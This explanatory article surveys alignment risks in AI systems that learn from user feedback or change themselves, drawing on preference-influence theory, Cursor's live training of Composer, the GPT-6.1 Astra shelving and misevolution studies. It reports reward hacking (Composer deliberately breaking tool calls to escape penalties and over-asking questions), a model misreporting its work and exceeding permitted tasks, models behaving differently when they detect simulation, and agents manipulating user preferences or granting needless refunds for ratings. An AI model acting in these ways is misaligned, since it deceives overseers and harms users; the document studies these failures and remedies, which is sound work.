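A flattering reply appeals to a preference the user already has. An agent might also earn higher ratings by changing the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically.

In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may earn the most reward by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. Alice would end up content, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

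Carroll and colleagues write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step is then R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the agent's action and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The agent tries to maximise the total over H steps:

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), from t = 0 to H − 1

Standard methods assume that θ never changes. If it does, someone has to decide which θ should judge each step.

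Suppose a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If we score each step by Bob's rating at the time, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 over two steps, +100 over three and +800 over ten. Over any period longer than two steps, the recommender therefore scores higher by changing Bob's preferences than by doing nothing.

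Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him, but it would work badly for someone who already believed in conspiracy theories. If that person began to change his mind, the system would try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

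They compared eight possible objectives and found a serious weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | The agent may gain by changing them, as with Bob |
| Her preferences at the end | The agent can change them first and earn approval afterwards |
| Her preferences at the start | The agent may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
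| The preferences she would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her to develop better ones, and may still influence her badly |
| Her preferences at each moment, as long as the agent doesn't affect how they develop | The agent may be unable to do anything useful |
| Her preferences at the present step, with no thought for later ones | The agent may offer clickbait, which pleases her now and disappoints her later |
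| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice, and the agent may still move her away from that set |
| Every set she might come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

You can't tell from the ratings alone which kinds of influence are acceptable. Suppose a music teacher's app urges a boy to practise the piano. He hates it at first and loves it later, and his ratings are the same as Bob's. Most people would approve of the app and not of the recommender, but a rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. Someone has to make a moral judgement about which changes are good for a person. Carroll and colleagues were cautiously optimistic that agents could still behave acceptably, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

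This matters for OpenAI's plan, announced in its first post, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The plan could discourage flattery that users soon tire of, because their later ratings would be lower. But a longer period also gives an agent more time to benefit from changing what its user wants, as the example with Bob shows. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, and the faulty version was in full use for only a few days. An assistant that someone consults for years would have far more opportunity to cause such a change.

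### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It named hallucination (made-up information), deception, unreliability and personality as examples. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

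Three months later, users objected when OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the older models, including GPT-4o, disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," its author wrote, explaining that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

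Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it again.

Part of the trouble was that GPT-5 was more than one model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes a router that sent each question either to a model that reasoned at length or to a faster, less capable one. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traced the anger to the router. Users couldn't tell which model would answer their next question, and Altman said ChatGPT would start to show which one it was using.

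People wanted back a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so their protest wasn't simply a demand for flattery. They had grown used to the model's manner, and some depended on it. Counting negative flips wouldn't detect the loss of a familiar tone. Restoring the old model addressed that loss directly, because people could keep the assistant they knew while others moved to the new one. The protest also shows why user satisfaction is hard to interpret, since strong attachment to a model can reflect real help, dependence or both.

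A clearer case of OpenAI blocking a launch came on 28 September 2026, when the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't met its standards for safety and alignment. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

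The model was better in other respects. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said these gains weren't enough. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

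In April 2025, OpenAI had let good results outweigh a warning about behaviour, but this time it let the warning outweigh the results. That is consistent with its promise, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. Its agents had attacked another company's systems that summer, and it faced a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a more obvious danger than one that praises its users too much. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that passed its safety tests and pleased its users but seemed slightly off to a few of its staff.

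## A coding agent retrained on its users every few hours

OpenAI took several days to notice and begin withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. A company that updates its model every five hours could release more than a dozen versions in that time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described such a schedule in March 2026. Its agent, Composer, reads, writes and edits programs at a user's request, and Cursor trains it on users' reactions.

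*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then checks the updated model for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle begins again. At the fastest rate, someone could work with two or three versions of Composer in a day.

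Cursor also trains Composer on simulated programming tasks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Learning from real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them. This is a good reason to do it, because simulated users have proved much more cooperative than real ones.

### Why the data must be recent

Cursor tries to train each version on reactions to that same version, which researchers call on-policy training. The reason lies in the method, called a policy gradient. It makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. If J is the average reward and θ stands for the model's weights, the direction in which to change the weights is

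∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is a situation, a is the action taken, R is its reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. E is the average over actions the current model takes. An update changes how often the model takes each action, so the old records no longer give the right average.

An early version of an agent might explain too few of its edits, so users reward the explanations it does give. Several updates later, it explains nearly everything, and users find this tiresome. Training on reactions to the early version would still push it to explain more, even though users now want fewer explanations. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of overshooting as one reason to avoid training on old data.

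Reweighting old records by importance sampling, as in the insulin study, works poorly for long sessions. Even if the new version is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to take each of fifty steps, the session's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

Live training has its own drawbacks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, compared it with training in simulation. In a simulation, he explained, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, which shows whether one attempt was better than another. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so it's hard to tell whether a failure means the agent chose badly or the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches of data for each update. Federico Cassano, who led research on the next model, Composer 2, added that the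 model has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used this technique on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

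0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward when p is above 25 per cent. LookOut compared a probability with a written threshold, but Tab's threshold is only implicit in the rewards, so training has to build it into the weights. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed, so on these figures the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70.

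### What Cursor measured for Composer

Cursor ran A/B tests of live training on Composer 1.5. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent.

These figures come from Cursor itself, and Jackson and colleagues give no error ranges, sample sizes, starting rates or outside checks. Cursor has enough users to measure small changes precisely, but readers can't tell whether it did. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward, since Cursor trains on users' responses. If so, the results have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B tests, which used thumbs ratings to judge a model partly trained on them. A faulty edit can also stay in the code because nobody has found the mistake.

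By the end of March, Cursor was already replacing the model that the figures described. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reported the release of Composer 2 on 20 March. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and Techzine attributed the gain to better pretraining and to reinforcement learning on long tasks. In the interview, Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top".

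Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes harder simulated tasks and a new way to correct individual mistakes, but doesn't mention live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that outside tests placed the model third on an index of coding agents. Those tests measure how well the finished agent writes programs, so they can't show how much live training contributed.

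### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failing a task by making one. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Cursor keeps its actual rewards secret, but a simple case shows the incentive. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an honest attempt with a probability p of success has an expected reward of

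p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on those tasks a broken call that scores 0 does better.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Training can produce this behaviour without the agent planning it. A discarded example doesn't change the weights, so discarding broken calls doesn't directly make them more likely. But on hard tasks, training keeps making honest attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions, including broken calls, become more likely.

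Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. An honest attempt is then better whenever it has any chance of success, as the last column shows. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the problem.

The other fault was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

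If a question simply earned 0, the formula above would make the agent edit whenever its chance of success was better than even, and the decline would stop there. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't describe. One reward with this property is the average score of the edits made, leaving out requests that end in a question. That average rises as the agent edits less, provided it skips the hardest requests first. Suppose an agent receives equal numbers of easy, medium and hard requests, and its edits succeed on 95, 80 and 60 per cent of them. If it always edits, its success rate is 78 per cent. If it asks questions about the hard requests instead, the success rate of its edits rises to 88 per cent, and if it edits only for the easy ones, to 95 per cent.

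Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited, and it changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. It didn't publish the new reward. One possible correction is to penalize each question. In the simple case, a penalty of 0.2 makes the agent edit when 2p − 1 is greater than −0.2, or p is above 40 per cent. A penalty of 1 would make it attempt every edit with any chance of success, which would bring back the overeager editing that Cursor also wanted to avoid.

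Someone reading individual conversations could easily miss this fault, because asking before a risky edit is often sensible. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure that would help to reveal it:

D = Pr(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here g_t(x) is the kind of action that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which the next version chooses a different kind. A change may be an improvement, so a high D only means that someone should inspect the requests that changed. D doesn't count changes to an answer's content, such as a good edit replaced by a worse one.

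The operator has to compare new versions with an older one that it keeps for the purpose, as well as with the version just before. If the share of requests that end in an edit falls by half a percentage point with each update, every update may look acceptable. But after 20 updates, which take about four days at Cursor's fastest rate, the share has fallen by ten points.

### Faults that users don't notice

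Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so their reaction to each hack in effect serves as a bug report.

Cursor's examples support this only in part. A user whose task ended with a broken tool call could presumably see that Composer hadn't done the work, but Cursor discarded the example, so the user's reaction never affected training. Cursor discovered through monitoring that Composer was asking too many questions. A user's dissatisfaction corrects the model only if the operator records it and includes it in the reward.

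Feedback can penalise a fault only if the user notices it before responding. At the time of the March account, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a program crashes on certain files. An honest repair works 80 per cent of the time, while a shortcut hides the error message and leaves the fault in place. If the reward is 1 when the edit seems to work and −1 when it doesn't, the honest repair gets 0.6 on average. The shortcut gets 1 − 2q, where q is the proportion of users who notice it in time. Its average reward is therefore higher when q is below 20 per cent, the rate at which honest repairs fail.

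Cursor's claim therefore holds for obvious faults, such as a program that won't start, but is much weaker for a security hole that nobody finds until the following year. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users judging a complete result instead of a single edit. That may expose more faults, but some will still appear too late.

Developers can also look for cheating in simulations. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used monitoring agents and found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate agent that searched training environments for exploitable weaknesses. The developers fixed each one and ran the agent again until it found no more.

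That method can miss weaknesses that a model discovers only as it improves. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired the simulated tasks during training. They changed the task so that the exploit no longer worked, but left the reward for a successful exploit unchanged so that the model had no incentive to hide it. In 20 controlled experiments, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9 to 0.06 per cent. The share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent.

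These results weaken the argument that only real users can expose cheating. But Cassano said a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and behave differently there, so an operator still has to watch what it does in real use.

### The case for agents that never stop learning

Live training is risky, but an agent that stops learning can become unsafe too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward and can't reach an ideal policy with the time and computing power it has. They allow that some agents can stop, such as a program that has solved checkers and has nothing left to learn. But most agents work in a world that keeps changing and is too complex for them to represent fully. Parts wear out, people change their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. The agent's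 own actions also change what it faces next.

Their example of this last problem is Lyft. In 2021 the ride-hailing company introduced a program that learned from the results of its matches between drivers and passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's researchers credited the program with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. They also admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested it extensively, alternating between policies, before using it everywhere.

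Behdin and colleagues show the danger of a fixed policy with a simulated pendulum. The agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while rust gradually stiffens the joint. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and let the copy continue without learning. As the rust built up, the copies failed because they hadn't learned to push hard enough. The learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. On a pendulum without rust, later copies did just as well as the agent that kept learning.

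The experiment shows that a fixed policy can fail when conditions change, but the experiment's reward was always correct and its goal never changed. Composer's faults came from an incorrect reward, and continual learning would have made them worse until somebody changed the reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that the operator can trust, but they include acceptance rates among these, and users can accept code with hidden faults.

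They also cite Tab's higher acceptance rate as a benefit of continual learning. But Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor, not with a copy of the new model that had stopped learning. The comparison shows that training on users' reactions helped, but not that the training had to continue.

Behdin and colleagues argue that as the world changes, a fixed policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and that both are risky. For the patient who takes up running, for example, a dose that was safe last month may now be too high. This is their reply to the objection that fixed policies are safer because an operator can test them thoroughly before release. They recommend that operators monitor a learning agent continuously and keep a fallback policy ready. They also suggest deliberately changing rewards and conditions during development to see how the agent adapts.

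They also argue that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It describes training Llama 2 7B, an older open model, to reduce toxic language, then bias, and then harmful answers. With one training method, the model passed the final safety test perfectly but gave toxic answers 93 per cent of the time, because learning the later rules had largely erased the first one. Newer models or other methods may do better, but an operator that adds a rule has to test the old ones again.

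### Tests that describe an old version

The strongest objection to continual learning is that every test applies to a version that will soon be replaced. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that current safety tests treat an AI system as finished, although what it learns in use can change both its abilities and its tendencies. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the resulting "loss of certification" the main drawback of learning after release, greater than the cost of computing. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights.

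The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write attack code. Some users reply that they are security professionals who need it for their work. Many are telling the truth and are pleased when the assistant gives in. If their satisfaction is the reward, the assistant gradually refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it and its original test report still describes it as cautious.

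Cursor partly avoids the objection because it tests every new checkpoint before release. This is practical because most of its users can share one model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after each change would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to test.

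The five-hour cycle also limits which tests Cursor can run. An outside review that takes two weeks would be 67 versions out of date when it was finished. Repeated testing adds to the total risk of approving a bad update, as it did for the dose calculator. With a 5 per cent tolerance for each test, the guaranteed limit on that total risk would reach 100 per cent after 20 updates, or about four days.

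An operator can limit how far the agent moves from a thoroughly tested version. *SafeAnchor* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model on 200 harmful requests after each round of adaptation. If the model's refusal rate has dropped too far below the original rate, the system trains it further to restore the refusals. Because the comparison is with the original model, many small declines can't add up unnoticed. However, the check covers only refusals of harmful requests, so a model could pass it while becoming worse at protecting a user's files.

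Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent develops as well as how it behaves on release. Developers would run copies of the agent through long simulated histories, pause their learning at intervals to test them, and use the results to forecast how the released agent will change. An automatic circuit breaker would stop or reverse learning when the forecasts became unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in experience may lead to very different behaviour, so even a large set of harmless histories can't prove that every history is harmless. Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work for a general-purpose agent that keeps changing its weights.

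A simpler option is to train on one schedule and release on another. Composer needs fresh data every few hours because of how Cursor trains it, not because programming changes that quickly. An operator could give the newest checkpoints to volunteers and give everyone else a version that had passed slower, more thorough tests. The volunteers would have to supply enough data and do work similar enough to other users' for the lessons to carry over.

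## Agents that change their own model, memory, tools and workflow

Cursor's staff decided what Composer learned from and tested each new version before releasing it. A self-evolving agent does much of this work itself. It may set its own practice tasks, save lessons from its successes, write new tools or rearrange the steps it follows. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such changes make agents less safe. They use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harmful behaviour without anyone attacking it.

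They describe an agent by the four parts it can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

These are its language model, memory, tools and workflow. When the agent finishes task i, it has a record τᵢ of what it saw and did, and feedback rᵢ, which may come from a user, an automatic test or its own assessment. An update function f uses these to produce the next version of the agent:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

If the agent only saves a note, only mem changes. The designer looks for the update function f that gives the highest total score over many tasks, and the score usually measures only how well the agent did them. Suppose two update functions improve a coding agent equally, but one also makes it willing to write malicious programs. If none of the tasks includes a request for such a program, both functions get the same score.

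### Training on tasks the model sets itself

In the Absolute-Zero method, a model makes up programming tasks and learns by solving them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the model needs no outside data. Shao and colleagues tested four published models before and after this training. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, and the last column covers 160 requests for malicious code.

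| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench | Refusals of malicious code requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not reported |
| Base, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not reported |
| Coder, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Nothing in the self-made tasks was explicitly harmful. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing the models every ten, safety declined gradually. These models weren't very safe to begin with, though. The coding models initially refused only about a third of the malicious requests, so their results show how easily training can remove a weak habit of refusing, and a stronger habit might last longer.

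Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks that become harder as it improves. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of test cases before training and 55.3 per cent after. The rate rose from 18 to 71 per cent on phishing websites but fell from 44 to 13 per cent on tests meant to keep out automated programs. Each category had only about 14 cases, so the overall rise is better evidence than the change in any one category.

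*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that trained themselves by reinforcement learning. They became less truthful and easier to trick into harmful answers with each round.

### Lessons from ordinary programming

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding agent, reviews its attempts at programming problems, writes down what worked and reads these lessons when it gets a new problem. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds. They then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious code, once without the lessons and once with them.

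Without the lessons, it refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4 per cent). With them, it refused 87 (54.4 per cent), and the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses it gave with the lessons were neither refusals nor successes, and probably included incomplete or irrelevant code, for which the judging model had intermediate scores.

A fall this large can't be chance, but the lessons may not have caused all of it. Without memory, the instructions only told the model, in one sentence, that it was a helpful coding assistant. With memory, they also told it to use strategies from earlier successes to help complete the current task, which encourages it to complete any task it is given. The prompt was much longer with memory, too. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third condition with the memory instructions but unrelated text in place of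 the lessons.

The researchers tried to fix this by telling the model that the memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent with the same lessons in memory, which suggests that the wording of the instruction mattered. Operators still have a practical problem, because any agent with a memory needs some instruction about how to use it. But the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary programming lessons reduce refusals by themselves.

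### An agent that learns to give refunds

Feedback can also lead an agent to store lessons that are harmful in themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent saves its highly rated interactions and later looks up the ones most similar to a new request.

Suppose a shop's agent has given ten refunds, all for broken goods, and nine of those customers rated it highly. It has also answered twenty questions about the shop's policies, and twelve of those customers rated it highly. If a customer then asks how exchanges work, an agent that picks the action with the best record will offer a refund instead of answering, because refunds have a success rate of 90 per cent and answers 60 per cent.

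The agent could avoid this mistake by sorting its records by type of request, since it has never given a refund in answer to a question. But if it tries one anyway and the customer gives it top marks, it will have evidence that refunds work for questions too, and every further refund will strengthen that evidence. More data won't correct the error, because the ratings measure how pleased the customer is, not what the refund cost the shop.

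Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases of this kind, which they wrote for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model the past success rates of the available actions, three examples of success, three of failure, and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did this least often and Gemini most often. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini reassured him and suggested deep breaths.

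This is reward hacking, as in Composer's case, but here it happened without any training. The researchers report that without memory, the rate of unsafe choices was zero for every model. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the judging model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was asked whether the assistant's memory of earlier interactions had led it to an inappropriate decision. An assistant with no memory could hardly fail that test, so if the researchers used the same question for both conditions, the zero was almost guaranteed. A human judge also assessed the responses, which helps catch the judging model's errors but doesn't fix the problem with the question.

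The prompts also pushed the models towards the bad choice. The customer service prompt called the agent an optimiser and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so a model that gave needless refunds was partly doing what its operator had asked. With only 40 cases, a rate of 60 per cent could easily be off by ten or fifteen points. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows how these models respond to a misleading record, but not how often real work would produce one.

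In one simulation, though, the researchers let the record build up by itself. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings. An operator running the same tests would have seen five sets of steady results and had no warning of the collapse.

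This experiment illustrates how one event can change an agent, but it is small and uses an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. It is also hard to tell how the simulated customer scored refunds, because the scoring instructions printed with this experiment in the paper's appendix are for a different test, in which a sales agent earns a high score only by lying about a drone.

### Later tests of memory

Two studies give further evidence that memory can make agents less safe. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often when the agent's memory was removed. The first test used a constructed set of memories, but the pattern was similar with A-MEM, a more realistic system that organises and revises what it stores. *TAME* (2026) followed agents through series of harmless tasks and found that their abilities could improve while their safety, privacy or fairness declined or fluctuated,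 depending on the subject.

One reason may be the way agents choose which memories to keep. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selecting memories by task success tends to discard the ones that matter for safety. For example, an agent may have a note to ask before deleting a customer's files. Following the note never helps the agent finish sooner and sometimes delays it, so a program that keeps only the most useful notes may drop this one, leaving no record of the rule in memory. An operator can prevent this by keeping such rules outside the memory, as Agent-C did with the shop's rules about refunds.

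Agents can also learn from experience with less harm. *TAME* proposes adding an evaluator to the agent that does the work, so that together they decide which memories to reinforce and which to use cautiously. It reports that this reduced the loss of safety while the agent still performed well on its tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes EchoSafe, which stores reflections that help a model judge whether a request is safe in its context. EchoSafe works with images as well as text, and the survey cautions that it does not guarantee safety for agents with text memories in general.

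An operator could test its own agent with the method in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). The researchers keep the model fixed while the agent builds up memory from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. They then give it separate, harmful instructions and compare the results with those from before it had this memory. The memory comes from the agent's own tasks instead of handwritten histories, and the test covers requests that the agent's ordinary work would never include.

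### Tools that outlive their first task

Shao and colleagues tested self-made tools by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. In the second, a security flaw could do real damage. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, with an average of 65.5 per cent. In about half of these failures, the saved tool was flawed. In the others, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task required.

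In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A reviewer might reasonably have approved the tool when the agent wrote it, because its fixed list of fields suited the customer records. The researchers suggest checking a tool again whenever the agent uses it for something new, although they haven't tested this.

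It isn't clear how much of the harm came from reusing tools. Agents often write insecure code the first time too, and the reported rates don't include a comparison with agents that had to write new code for the second task.

Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. In one study, researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. No model refused more than 7.3 per cent of the samples. However, the instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference and checking. When told to assess safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5 per cent, so the low refusal rates reflect the instructions as well as the models' abilities. Even with the safety instruction, these two models failed to refuse nearly a third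 of the malicious samples, which is far too many for an agent that installs tools without supervision.

### A workflow that drops refusals

For the workflow, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the best sequence of steps for a task. AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer, then revised the workflow over 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. The best workflow wrote three answers independently and then chose one of them. The model was still Qwen2.5-72B, but its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

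The researchers found that the last step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful. A simple calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the last step picks a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. The probability of that is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 per cent, close to the observed 5.6. The close match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request aren't really independent. If the model nearly always gave the same response each time, the extra attempts would make little difference.

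Workflows are easy to read, but an operator who read this one would probably have approved it, because writing several answers and keeping the best is a sensible way to solve programming problems. To find the problem, the operator would have had to test the whole agent on harmful requests.

### How much safety the repairs restored

Most of the remedies Shao and colleagues tried added a sentence or two to a prompt. For the model trained on its own tasks, they added a short round of safety training. The table shows the results for cases where they had also measured the agent before it changed.

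| Part and measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The loss in the model was small, and safety training recovered most of it. The prompts recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals in both the memory and workflow tests. These were low-effort first attempts, so better methods may well recover more, but adding a warning to the prompt does not solve the problem.

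The researchers also recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, testing changes before they take effect, and saving versions known to be safe so that the operator can restore one. A log would have been particularly useful for the refund agent, since its behaviour changed after a single event. The operator could have found the record of that refund and deleted it, which isn't possible for behaviour stored in the model's weights.

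### Choosing training examples by their gradients

A model can also gradually become less safe when operators retrain it themselves, even if their data are harmless. Researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which a model forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups the older remedies into three families. The first mixes in examples from earlier tasks, which requires storing them and may raise privacy problems. The second penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third adds separate weights for each task, which makes the model larger and can keep it from using what it learned in one task to help with another.

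Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which training examples do the damage, so that a developer could leave them out. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on an example. Its overall size, written as Gᵢ for example i, measures how hard that example pushes on the model:

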